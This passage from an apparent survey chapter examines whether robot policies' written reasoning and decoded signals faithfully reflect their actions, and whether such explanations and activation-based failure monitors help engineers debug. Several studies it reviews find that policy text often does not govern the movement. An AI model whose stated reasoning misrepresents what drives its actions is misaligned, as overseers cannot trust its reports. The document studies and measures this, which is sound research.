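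The training does little to make the robot's text accurate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two stages. Developers first train the policy on demonstrations with written annotations, then use reinforcement learning to reward good actions. In the second stage, the text usually influences the reward only through the action. The paper also compares the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, using 200 samples. An annotator judged whether each version's text fitted the scene. The predicted path often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

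Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. Writing text may help a policy just by giving it more computation before it acts, in which case the text would be functional without being faithful.

Writing text also takes time. *Fast ECoT* (2025) speeds it up by reusing earlier reasoning. One variant also runs the reasoning asynchronously, so the robot may act on text that describes a slightly earlier moment. To measure how much the action depends on the text, the researchers cut the reasoning off after a given number of steps, made the policy act at once, and compared this action with the one it chose after the full text. A large difference means the missing steps mattered. Differences were generally smaller for the asynchronous variant. The difference was also notably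 small when the policy wrote no reasoning at all, so it would have acted much the same without the text. The researchers suggest this is because they started from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning.

### Why the wording is not evidence

Nyman (2026), in *Behaviora*, describes a simulated arm that reaches out and touches a soft ball. The demonstration includes "inner speech", which Nyman programmed to put the arm's internal "episodes" into words, with sentences such as "I am not fully certain of the distance yet." But the program has no sensing or perception, so it never makes a distance estimate that could be uncertain.

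The program does contain a confidence value, written in by hand by Nyman, which affects how much the arm hesitates and how cautiously it approaches the ball. The arm's hesitation could therefore match its words perfectly without either being based on an estimate of distance. Nyman presents the system only as a conceptual demonstration, but an engineer who saw just the sentence and the hesitant arm might well look for a fault in the distance sensor.

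A trained policy could mislead an engineer in a similar way. If its training text is "the robot is placing the soup in the basket" whenever the arm carries a can across the table, the policy can learn to write this sentence from the camera image alone. It would then write the same sentence even when the arm was heading for where the basket used to stand.

### Editing the report

The test for this is to edit the report, keep the camera image the same, and see whether the movement changes. In Foutter and colleagues' notation, a policy that observes $o$, writes a text $z$ and then chooses an action $a$ has the form

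$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=\pi(z\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid z,o)$$

The last term depends on both the text $z$ and the image $o$, so the policy can select actions from the image alone. To test for this, the engineer replaces $z$ with an altered text $z'$ and compares $\pi(a\mid z',o)$ with $\pi(a\mid z,o)$. If the text changes from "soup" to "milk" and the arm still goes for the soup, the text does not determine which object the arm picks up.

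Checking that the text and the movement agree is easier, but the policy may derive each from the image independently. Foutter and colleagues show that a faithful policy must produce consistent texts and actions, but that consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They also trained a second model, Pinocchio, to score whether the text fits the images and whether its steps follow from one another, and used the score as a reward. They report that this improved faithfulness by 4% over an existing method that rewards agreement between text and action, and by 18% over rewarding only the path. These figures measure consistency, so they do not establish that the text caused the movement.

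Their strictest definition of faithfulness requires the final piece of text to determine the action without further input from the image. This is too strict for most robot arms, since "pick up the soup" does not specify the soup's position to the nearest centimetre. For debugging, engineers only need to know whether the text controls the things it mentions, such as the choice of object.

### Two tests of the same policy

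Trinh and colleagues applied the test to DeepThinkVLA on the LIBERO suite that varies the goal within one scene. They replaced the object names in the instruction, in the policy's text, or in both. In the last row of the table, the policy received a wrong instruction and the text it would have written for the correct one.

| Instruction | Policy's text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
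| Correct | Unedited | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Each figure comes from 600 rollouts. Putting wrong objects in only the text lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points, and supplying the correct text despite a wrong instruction recovered 47.8 points. Success rose on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. Replacing the text should have changed nothing if it had merely repeated what the policy could get from the image.

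The correct text only partly restored the policy's success rate, however, leaving it 38.0 points below normal. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The recovery may also come partly from removing the wrong text rather than from adding the correct one. Running the policy with a wrong instruction and no text would separate these two effects, but they did not do so.

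To see how wrong text alone affected the arm, the researchers watched five rollouts in which the instruction was to turn on the stove but the text named another object. The policy failed in two, both times after acting on the cream cheese that the text named. It succeeded in the other three, where the text named an object that was not in the scene. These results suggest that the text can redirect the arm when the named object is in the scene, but five rollouts of one task are too few to establish this.

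Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) also tested DeepThinkVLA in *When Reasoning Helps Action* and found that the kind of text had almost no effect on success. They used LIBERO-Plus, which adds distracting objects and changes in texture and lighting to the LIBERO tasks. They ran the same 100 episodes with each kind of text, always with the correct instruction.

| Text given to the policy | Success | Gripper commands that differed from the original run |
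|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | 0.0% |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Wrong about what the gripper holds | 87% | 26.7% |
| Wrong object | 87% | 25.8% |
| Wrong spatial relations | 88% | 24.2% |
| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant. The edits changed the gripper's commands, but edits that gave the opposite instruction changed them less often than gibberish did. No edit detectably changed how closely the hand approached the target. In these episodes, the policy reacted to changes in its text but did not follow the text's meaning.

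The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In an earlier experiment, Trinh and colleagues put wrong objects in the text on all four LIBERO suites. Success fell by 19.3 points on the goal suite, but only by 6.2 on the spatial suite, 4.7 on the long tasks and 3.2 on the object suite. As in the previous section's experiments with altered instructions, language mattered most where the task could not be inferred from the scene.

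This explanation may be incomplete. The average loss over the four suites is about 8 points, whereas the confidence interval for Karnik and colleagues' wrong-object edit extends only to a loss of 5 points. The edits differed, and 100 episodes are few for measuring an effect of this size. An engineer who wants to know whether to trust a policy's text should therefore run the test on the task that failed, preferably in a scene where several goals are possible.

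Other policies depend more on their reasoning text. Trinh and colleagues cite a study in which GraspVLA was given an instruction for one task and reasoning for another. It completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.20% of trials and never completed the instructed task. They also report that when people corrected ECoT's reasoning once per rollout, its success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

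### Correcting the text as the robot runs

Karnik and colleagues also developed a tool, TRUST, that corrects a policy's text as the policy writes it. A separate model uses the camera images and the text so far to estimate the probability that the finished text will be correct. If the probability is too low, TRUST takes the ten most likely next tokens and favours those that raise it. The policy stays the same, so any change in its behaviour has to come through the text.

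Researchers tried TRUST on DeepThinkVLA and on the driving model Alpamayo 1.5. In one driving scene, Alpamayo planned to continue because the light for traffic going straight was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted text that said to stop for the arrow, Alpamayo planned to slow towards a stop.

| | Alpamayo 1.5 | DeepThinkVLA |
|---|---|---|
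| Correct text, before and after | 75.9% → 90.0% | 69.3% → 90.2% (claims about what the gripper holds) |
| Behaviour, before and after | Collisions in 300 difficult clips: 15.3% → 10.7% | Task success: 78.9% → 78.3% |

In driving, better text led to better behaviour, at least in difficult situations. Over all 888 clips, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant. In manipulation, the corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. An AI model judged whether the texts were correct. A second model checked 100 of the driving scenes and found a similar improvement in accuracy, from 67.8% to 79.5%, but rated accuracy lower than the first model did.

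The researchers also compared DeepThinkVLA's stated intentions with its gripper's movements. When the text mentioned grasping or releasing, the fingers moved in the stated direction during the robot's next ten movements in 9.0% of cases, moved the other way in 14.9%, and stayed within two millimetres of their position in 76.1%. The 9.0% probably makes the policy look worse than it is, because the robot may need more than ten movements to reach an object before grasping it. It is more worrying that when the fingers did move, they went in the stated direction only 37.5% of the time.

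*Do What You Say* (2025) defines the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between a robot's written plan and what its movements bring about. It proposes generating several candidate actions and selecting those that follow the plan, which gives the plan some control over the movement even if the policy tends to ignore it. This only helps if at least one candidate follows the plan, and it also makes the robot more likely to carry out the plan when the plan is wrong.

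Correction is also slow. TRUST increases Alpamayo's computing time by about 81%, to about 2.3 seconds per decision on an H100, a data-centre processor. With DeepThinkVLA, each decision takes about 4.4 seconds on an older A100.

### Progress, the next event and uncertainty

LM-X, from August 2026, reports numbers and planned movements instead of sentences. The 6-billion-parameter VLA learned from more than 20,000 hours of robot data, including over 1,000 hours of failed attempts. It produces three signals along with its movements.

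The first, return-to-go, estimates how close the robot is to finishing. For every time step $t$ of a recorded attempt that ends at step $T$, the training label is

$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

where $r$ is −1 for every step before the last, 0 for the last step of a success, and a large penalty $-C$ for the last step of a failure. Forty steps before a success, the label is −40. Forty steps before a failure, with $C=500$, it is −540. The part of the network that predicts this value reads activations computed from the images and the instruction, but no joint readings.

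The second signal, event-to-go, is the sequence of movements up to the next event, such as closing the gripper on a part or inserting it into a slot. Software finds candidate events in the training data from cues such as gripper changes, and people check them. The sequence can be 60 steps long, twice as long as the chunk the robot carries out.

The third signal is the variance of the movement, which indicates how far off the policy expects its command to be. For an error $e$ and a predicted variance $\sigma^2$, training minimises

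$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$$

The first term penalises a small variance when the error is large, and the second penalises a large variance whatever the error. The total is lowest when $\sigma^2=e^2$, so a typical error of 0.2 should produce a variance of about 0.04. LM-X predicts this variance for the corrections that turn noise into a movement, then calculates the resulting uncertainty in the final movement.

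In the soup example, an engineer could check where the event-to-go sequence ends. If it ends beside the basket, the policy has probably chosen the wrong place. If it ends over the basket but the arm goes elsewhere, the fault is more likely in the short-term control. Lou and colleagues propose this kind of diagnosis, but say it gives only a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the signal.

They describe explanation as part of LM-X's control computation, but the three signals differ in how they reach the movement:

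- The return-to-go value feeds into both the event module and the action expert, so it can affect the movement directly.
- The event module passes its internal activations to the action expert, not the sequence that an engineer sees. In four of the seven real-robot tasks, the developers disconnected even this link because the policy did better without it in validation.
- The variance has no effect on the movement in the reported rollouts. The robot carries out the average prediction however uncertain it is.

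Editing the displayed event sequence or the variance would therefore change nothing. An engineer could overwrite the return-to-go value while keeping the images fixed, but Lou and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

In the developers' preliminary experiment on five simulated tasks, learning the signals appeared to improve control. A version trained only on actions succeeded 63.6% of the time. Adding the three signals during the final training raised this to 72.8%, and including them from the start raised it to 79.6%. This makes the signals functional in Foutter and colleagues' sense, but not necessarily faithful. Predicting progress may have improved the activations that all parts of the network share, even if the action expert hardly uses the progress value. Learning the signals can also make control worse. Training with events alone reduced success at opening a microwave from 54%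 to 16%.

On the seven real-robot tasks, the full model succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 50.7% for GR00T N1.7. Each task had only 20 trials, and the two models had different pretraining data, so the comparison can't show how much the signals contributed. The full training run took about 20 days on 64 Nvidia B200 processors, in addition to the work of checking events.

The signals described what was happening fairly well in the developers' tests. Return-to-go ranked the moments of an attempt in nearly the right order, with an average correlation of 0.91. A sudden rise in variance preceded failures by 1.54 seconds on average, using a threshold that also triggered a false alarm in 10% of successful attempts.

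One example shows why return-to-go needs an editing test. During a sorting task, it correctly fell when the robot abandoned an object without grasping it. But it also rose when a gripper entered the camera's view and fell when both grippers left. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the model may rely on cues such as whether a gripper is visible. An engineer who saw the value fall could therefore mistake a gripper moving out of view for a failed grasp.

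### A task stage that the camera cannot show

*SAGE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to keep track of the stage of its task. In one task, a robot has to press a yellow, a pink and a blue button in that order, raising its arm after each press. The buttons look almost the same before and after being pressed, so the camera image is nearly identical each time the arm is up. A policy that receives only the current image cannot determine which button comes next.

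SAGE estimates the stage $\hat s_t$ from the current observation $o_t$ and its previous estimate:

$$\hat s_t=f(\hat s_{t-1},o_t)$$

Training uses a stage label for every frame, and the output is a probability for each stage. To save work, people label only about 13% of the recorded episodes, which software selects to be as representative as possible. A model trained on those episodes then labels the rest.

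Like π0's action expert, the action module forms a movement from noise. During training, it sometimes receives the stage along with the image and sometimes only the image, so it learns to work both ways. When the robot runs, SAGE computes both versions and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{stage}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{stage}}-\epsilon_{\text{image}})$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the module predicts in the movement, and $w$ sets how strongly SAGE exaggerates the stage's effect. If one number in the prediction is 3 with the stage and 1 without it, and $w=1$, SAGE uses 5. If the stage makes no difference to the prediction, the formula leaves it unchanged.

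Wu and colleagues report 100% success under their standard evaluation on several real tasks of this kind. This is indirect evidence that the estimated stage governs the movement, since the robot could not have worked out from the image which button to press. The evidence would be weaker if each stage looked different, because the policy could then choose the right movement from the image even with a wrong stage estimate.

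An engineer can test the link between the stage and the movement by setting the stage by hand while the camera sees the same scene. With the stage set to "pink", the robot should press the pink button even if it has not yet pressed the yellow one. The engineer has to edit the previous estimate $\hat s_{t-1}$, because SAGE combines it with the image and uses the result to compute both the movement and the new stage. Changing only the newly displayed stage would not affect the movement until the next step.

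A stage also gives an engineer much less information than a written plan or an event sequence. In the soup example, the reported stage might correctly be "place the can" whether the arm was heading for the basket or for the spot where the basket used to stand. The engineer would know that the robot had identified the right stage, but would still have to find out why the arm was heading for the wrong place.

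## Whether the explanations help engineers find and fix faults

Even if the engineer with the misplaced soup can has a timeline of facts decoded from the policy, and patching has confirmed that the decoded basket position directs the arm, the engineer may not repair the robot any faster than with a video and a few print statements. To find out whether the explanation helps, researchers have to watch some engineers work with it and others work without it.

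### How to measure whether an explanation helps

One way to test an explanation of a robot's behaviour is to give it to people, change the situation and ask them to predict what the robot will do next. For example, if the basket has moved, people who were told that the policy replays a memorised path should predict that the robot will miss it, while people who were told only that "the robot is placing the soup in the basket" will probably expect it to succeed.

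Locating a planted fault is closer to an engineer's real job. The experimenter breaks one part of a working robot, for instance by shifting the estimated basket position by five centimetres, and asks engineers to find the cause. Because the experimenter knows the cause, he or she can count the correct diagnoses and time them. The soup fault has four possible causes, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. A useful tool has to beat both guessing and whatever the engineers already use. The experimenter can also carry out the repair the engineers propose and check whether it works with the basket in new places.

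Some of the planted faults should be ones the tool describes wrongly. A probe trained only on successful rollouts may indicate a grasp when the gripper has closed on nothing, and an engineer who trusts it could do worse than one without a probe. A test that includes only faults the tool handles well would miss this.

Such experiments are hard to run. Collett and MacDonald (2010) point out in *An Augmented Reality Debugging System for Mobile Robot Software Engineers* that programmers differ widely in performance, so a valid comparison needs many of them. Realistic faults are also hard to devise. Programmers may be unaware of the assumptions they built into their own code, and when they debug someone else's they first have to discover that person's assumptions.

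Asking people whether they liked an explanation or whether they trust the robot is much easier than testing whether the explanation helps them find and fix faults. But a clear explanation that names the wrong part could score well on both questions, even though it would slow an engineer down more than having no explanation.

### Roboticists debugging their own programs

Collett and MacDonald's tool, ARDev, draws a robot's data over live camera images of the robot and its surroundings. A laser reading appears as a line from the scanner to the place where the software registered an obstacle. If the line ends in mid-air, the programmer can see at once that something is wrong.

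Five robot programmers tried it. Each wrote one program that made a robot approach the nearest object and another that made it search for a particular object. All five finished within two to three hours. There was no comparison group without the tool and no formal measure of performance, so the study can't show that ARDev saved anyone time. It does record which errors the programmers found with it:

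- One programmer saw that the calculated direction of the target was wrong. The overlay did not show why, and print statements led to the cause.
- Another found mistakes in coordinate systems, and a calculation that left out the angle at which the laser scan begins.
- In one search program, the overlay showed the robot picking out a wall as the object.
- In one approach program, the target kept changing. This cleared the code that followed the target and put the blame on the code that chose it.
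- In another search program, sensor noise made the detected edges of objects flicker, which was hard to notice in a stream of printed numbers.

In most of these cases, the programmer noticed that an internal state did not match the real scene. The list is probably incomplete, because the participants needed regular reminders to write their bugs down.

Collett had already tried the tool on an arm that had to pick up a block. The overlay showed the gripper at the correct point, but the real gripper was off to one side. So the program was sending the arm to the right place, and the arm's cheap motors were at fault. An engineer could identify a motor failure in the soup example in the same way. But Collett developed ARDev, so he was better at using it than most engineers would be.

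In 2022, Ikeda and Szafir ran a larger study based on this one, *Advancing the Design of Visual Debugging Tools for Roboticists*. They analysed the work of 24 roboticists from two universities, who had used ROS for about two years on average. Each person programmed a small wheeled robot using one of three displays: RViz, the standard ROS viewer; a flat view from above; or an augmented-reality headset that overlaid the data on the room. All three showed the robot's map, laser readings and planned path. They also showed the detected position of a target and the position the robot's localisation software had estimated for it, so a programmer could tell a detection error from a localisation error.

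In the first task, participants had 30 minutes to make the robot drive up to a visual marker in front of it. In the second, they had an hour to make it search a room for the marker.

| Display | Completed the first task | Completed the second task |
|---|---|---|
| RViz | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Flat view from above | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Augmented reality | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

These counts give no reason to prefer one display. If RViz users really had a 75% chance of finishing the first task and users of the flat view a 50% chance, a study would need about 58 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The second task is even less informative about the displays because anyone who had failed the first task received help or a working program before starting the second.

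The study also had no group without a display and no planted faults; participants dealt with whatever errors they made in their own code. The conditions differed in other ways too. Only the headset could measure distances, and a bug in the RViz condition showed the wrong coordinate axes. Participants also started out more familiar with RViz (3.29 out of 5, by their own rating) than with augmented reality (2.00).

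Ikeda and Szafir mainly analysed what the roboticists said about their displays. Eleven of the 24 said the display helped them check what the robot was perceiving, and ten said it gave them insight into their code. One headset user discovered that the robot's estimate of its own movement was wrong and that it needed a restart. A flat-view user ruled out several reasons why the robot wasn't moving, and thought this was faster than printing the data. These comments are good evidence that roboticists use displayed states to narrow down the causes of a fault, but not that the displays help them find more faults or find them sooner.

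Some participants described the limits of a display. One had misunderstood how the robot responds to waypoints and got no help from the flat view, which showed the waypoints but not the rule for following them. A headset user waited for the robot to move, unaware that the program had stopped with a syntax error, which appeared only on the computer behind them. Twenty of the 24 participants still used print statements. Eight asked to see the robot's programmed route before it moved and to replay its past actions, as engineers can with a recorded timeline.

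### What motion-planning experts ask for

Engineers may also need different explanations from the ones researchers find easy to generate. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues sent a questionnaire to people with at least a year's experience of motion planning. The 29 who qualified had a median of four years' experience. Nearly all worked or studied at universities, and one was in industry.

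Participants gave most of their explanations about the planner's method, such as its settings or time limit, when asked why planners fail or return unexpected paths. When the questionnaire asked which explanations would be useful, many answers concerned the problem itself, such as an object that is too far away or a cluttered scene. Participants also wanted to know why planning took so long, why the planner didn't find a better path and why two constraints conflicted.

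The participants then criticised explanations from the prototypes described earlier, which change a planning problem and solve it again. One explanation gave the planner's time limit as the reason for an unexpected path. Three participants replied that it should include why the better path takes longer to find, and one remarked that running time is usually a symptom, not a cause. Another explanation gave only the chosen path's lower cost as the reason. One participant thought this would help a new user but was trivial to an expert. Seven of the 29 participants wanted explanations to include a suggested change, such as moving an object two centimetres closer so that the robot could grasp it.

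An engineer would probably object that many explanations of neural policies describe a fault without giving its cause or a way to fix it. For example, "the new basket position does not reach the action expert" is more specific than "the policy failed", but the engineer still has to find out why the position does not reach it and what training data would change that.

The participants expected explainable planners to speed up debugging. The questionnaire measured that expectation and their preferences, but it did not include a debugging task.

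### What lay observers learn from a planner's display

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), researchers at the University of Bath, measured understanding directly in *Improving Robot Transparency*, but mostly in people who had never built a robot. They used R5, a small tracked robot that searches for people. Half the participants saw only the robot, and the other half also saw ABOD3, the display that lights up parts of a reactive planner's plan as they run. In one experiment, 45 people watched a video, and in another, 55 visitors to a science centre watched the robot itself. Of these 100 people, 25 were programmers and 18 had worked with a robot.

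Participants described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person near it was doing. A researcher who did not know their group gave each answer up to two points for accuracy. Participants also said whether they understood the robot's objective.

| | Video, robot only | Video, with display | Live, robot only | Live, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
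| Accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |

The display nearly doubled the accuracy scores, and the difference was statistically significant in both experiments. The two experiments' scores aren't strictly comparable. A question about why the robot stopped was ambiguous, so the researchers left it out of the video experiment's scores and reworded it for the live test. Some participants may also have read their answers off the screen, where one part of the plan was labelled "Detect Human". A question about what the robot would do next would have been harder to answer this way.

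The last row of the table shows that participants' own reports of understanding were a poor guide to their accuracy. Without the display, 68% of the video group said they understood the robot, but the group's average score was below two out of six. With the display, accuracy rose sharply, but the share who said they understood hardly changed. Some participants with science or engineering degrees wrongly said the robot was mapping the room or looking for certain colours, even when they could see the display.

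Wortham and Rogers had R5's planner announce its choices aloud instead of showing them. In their initial experiments, this improved participants' understanding about as much as the display had.

None of this shows that ABOD3 helps engineers. A visitor can learn from the display that R5 searches for people, but the robot's programmer already knows that. The programmer needs to find out, for example, why the search fails in one corner of the room. Wortham and colleagues write that lay observers and technical specialists need different levels of detail.

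Asking people whether they trust a robot is an even weaker substitute for testing whether they understand it. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) tested a phone version of the display, which drew R5's plan beside the robot in the camera image. Most of the 45 observers had no background in science or engineering. Seventeen of 20 people with the app said they would trust such a robot in their home, compared with 11 of 20 without it. App users also rated the robot as friendlier and more alive. The paper labels its two groups inconsistently, but its discussion attributes the higher ratings to the app.

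Rotsidis and colleagues did not score the accuracy of participants' descriptions and published only a sample of them. They suggest that app users may have trusted the robot more because they could see that it had no recording equipment. Yet one app user in the sample wrote that the robot was "occasionally taking pictures", as did someone without the app. In *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, Wortham and Theodorou reviewed the literature on how transparency affects trust and usefulness and found the relationship complex. During debugging, a display that exposes a fault ought to lower an engineer's trust in the robot.

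### Detecting failures from a policy's activations

All of these studies used hand-written controllers or planners. None had an engineer use a probe, a sparse autoencoder or activation patching to diagnose a neural policy, so they provide no direct evidence on whether those tools help. For VLAs, researchers have tested whether software can recognise a failing rollout from the activations, which is a more limited question.

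*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to do this. The training data are successful and failed rollouts, each with a single label for how it ended, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. At every time step, the detector takes the activation $e_\tau$ from the policy's last layer and turns it into a number between 0 and 1. One version adds these numbers up to get a failure score:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

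Here $g$ is the small network and $\sigma$ is the same function that linear probes use. Suppose each step adds 0.1 while the robot carries the can normally. After 20 steps, the score is 2. If the can then slips and each further step adds 0.9, the score passes a threshold of 6 five steps later. Another version of SAFE uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps.

At each moment in a rollout, the threshold is the average score of successful rollouts at that moment plus a margin, $\delta_t=\mu_t+h_t$. The engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, such as 5%, and a statistical method called conformal prediction sets the margin so that at most this share of new successful rollouts should trigger an alarm. The guarantee holds only if the new rollouts resemble those used for calibration. SAFE calibrated the threshold on tasks the detector had trained on and then tested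 it on others, where the actual false-alarm rate could be higher.

The table compares detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on tasks they had not trained on. The AUC, which requires no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 50%. SimplerEnv is a simulator that imitates the conditions of well-known real-robot datasets.

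| Policy and benchmark | SAFE, summed version | Nearest neighbours in activations | Best method that compares ten sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 73.5% | 69.5% | 65.4% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 80.4% | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.3% | 70.3% | 75.2% |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 84.8% | 71.3% | 73.7% |

The nearest-neighbour method has no trained network. It measures whether the current activation is closer to stored activations from failures or from successes. It averaged 73.9%, compared with 78.0% for SAFE, so this simple comparison can detect much of what SAFE detects. The methods in the last column have the policy generate several possible movements and measure how much they disagree. These methods beat the summed version of SAFE in two of the four rows, although that column shows only the best of several methods, chosen after the results were known. Generating ten movements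 instead of one also made π0 take 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long, whereas SAFE added less than a millisecond.

Scores based on how uncertain a policy was about its own action tokens did much worse, averaging between 54% and 62% on new tasks. A policy may therefore fail without first being visibly uncertain.

SAFE also reports tests of π0-FAST on a real arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. The summed version had the highest AUC in these tests. In the paper's examples, it raised the alarm after the arm had frozen or an object had slipped out of the gripper. In simulation, the alarm sometimes came before the point where a person watching the video judged that the rollout had failed.

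Later detectors build on this work. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports higher detection scores than SAFE on LIBERO's ten long tasks. In one comparison it scores 0.852 against 0.823 for SAFE's better version, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs, though some of the other gaps are larger. *SAFECAST* (2026) adapts SAFE's training and calibration for working conditions that differ from those of the calibration rollouts, where SAFE's guarantee on false alarms may not hold.

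*OGAM* (October 2026) monitors a policy's attention to the objects in the scene. It tested four policies on ten instructions that all of them could carry out, then changed only the wording of the instructions. OpenVLA's success rate fell to 48% and π0.5's to 92%. The monitor stopped 87% to 100% of the failing rollouts, depending on the policy, and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of the successful ones. For OpenVLA, it stopped 58 of 67 failing rollouts and 3 of 63 successful ones. It typically stopped a failing rollout after 5 to 12 seconds, which saved 39% to 72% of the time the robot would have spent on it.

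A false-alarm rate of 5% can be a nuisance when failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 1,000 rollouts and a monitor has the rates measured for OpenVLA. It would catch about 17 of the failures and interrupt about 47 successful rollouts, so only about one alarm in four would be real. Someone who has to walk over to the robot for each alarm might soon switch the monitor off.

### Why an alarm is not a diagnosis

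A failure detector can rely on a pattern that usually accompanies failure, even if the pattern doesn't reveal the cause. The attention maps discussed earlier are a poor guide to why a policy reached for the wrong object, but attention can still be useful to a monitor if it tends to look different when a rollout is going badly. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (2026) monitors only the policy's commands, not its internal states. It compares such monitors on policies that output actions as tokens and on policies that output continuous movements, to find out which monitors predict failure for each design.

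SAFE's score is a single number, and it could rise in the same way for all four causes of the soup fault. In one of SAFE's examples, OpenVLA missed a grasp and carried on to the placing movement. The developers recognised the missed grasp from the camera images, not from the score. Every failure in the OGAM experiment came from a reworded instruction, a kind of planted fault, but the published figures measure only whether the monitor stopped the robot, not whether anyone could have used it to identify the wording as the cause.

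An alarm can still save an engineer some searching. If the score starts to rise while the arm is carrying the can towards an empty spot, the engineer knows which few seconds to examine and which activations to patch first. An alarm can also pick out the rollouts worth watching from thousands of recordings. Both uses seem plausible, but the tests of these detectors measured how well they classify rollouts, not how much time they save engineers.

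### Repairs with and without an explanation

A repair depends on an explanation if a different explanation would have led the engineer to make a different change. In Collett's first trial of ARDev, the robot kept turning on the spot. The overlay showed that the program's distances were right but its direction to the nearest object was wrong. Collett traced this to a software library that had swapped the smallest and largest angles of the laser scan. If the overlay had shown the correct direction, he would have looked for the fault in the steering code instead.

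Engineers can fix a fault by changing a neural policy's activations without knowing what caused it. An engineer could record one layer during successful and failed rollouts, average the activations in each group, and push the layer towards the successful average while the robot runs. The repair is useful if the robot then succeeds more often. But the engineer still doesn't know whether the original fault lay in locating the basket, choosing a goal or replaying a path, and so can't predict when it will return.

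Li's work with text latents, described earlier, is somewhere in between. It relied on the finding that the activations at the instruction's positions carry most of the information π0 needs to choose a task, but it worked without anyone having to interpret individual numbers or features.

The steering experiments with "slow" neurons and with a feature for carrying objects relied more on interpretation, because the researchers chose what to change by its apparent meaning. Both showed that these changes could shift the robot's behaviour in the expected direction. Neither started with a failing robot and made it succeed, so they tested the interpretation but did not yet show that it can help engineers repair a fault.

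Explanations may also improve without the robot getting better at its task. Karnik and colleagues' tool made DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning about the scene much more accurate but did not raise its task success.

The patching study of MolmoBot offers stronger evidence of practical value, because the researchers used its results to choose which few connections to keep when they retrained the model. The change simplified the model and did not fix a fault, but it shows that a causal finding can guide a change to a neural policy.

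To judge whether an explanation helped with a repair, engineers need to compare the repair with what they would have done without the explanation. For the soup policy, moving the basket a few times is enough to suggest the obvious remedy, which is to collect demonstrations with the basket in other places. Reading internal states would have to add something to this, such as evidence that the policy already encodes the basket's new position but does not use it to choose its actions. Engineers could then train two copies of the policy on the same number of new demonstrations, using that finding to choose the demonstrations for one copy and simply varying the basket's position for the other. If the first copy succeeded more often with the basket in places that neither had seen, the explanation would have been worth the effort of producing it.

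Repairs made directly to the activations also need a control. Engineers can apply random changes of the same size to the same layer to test whether the chosen direction matters, and run rollouts on other tasks to see what the repair has broken. Jin and colleagues found that removing a feature selected for one task often reduced success on other tasks about as much as on that one. An engineer who tested such an edit only on the soup task could fix that task without noticing that the robot had become worse at picking up the milk.
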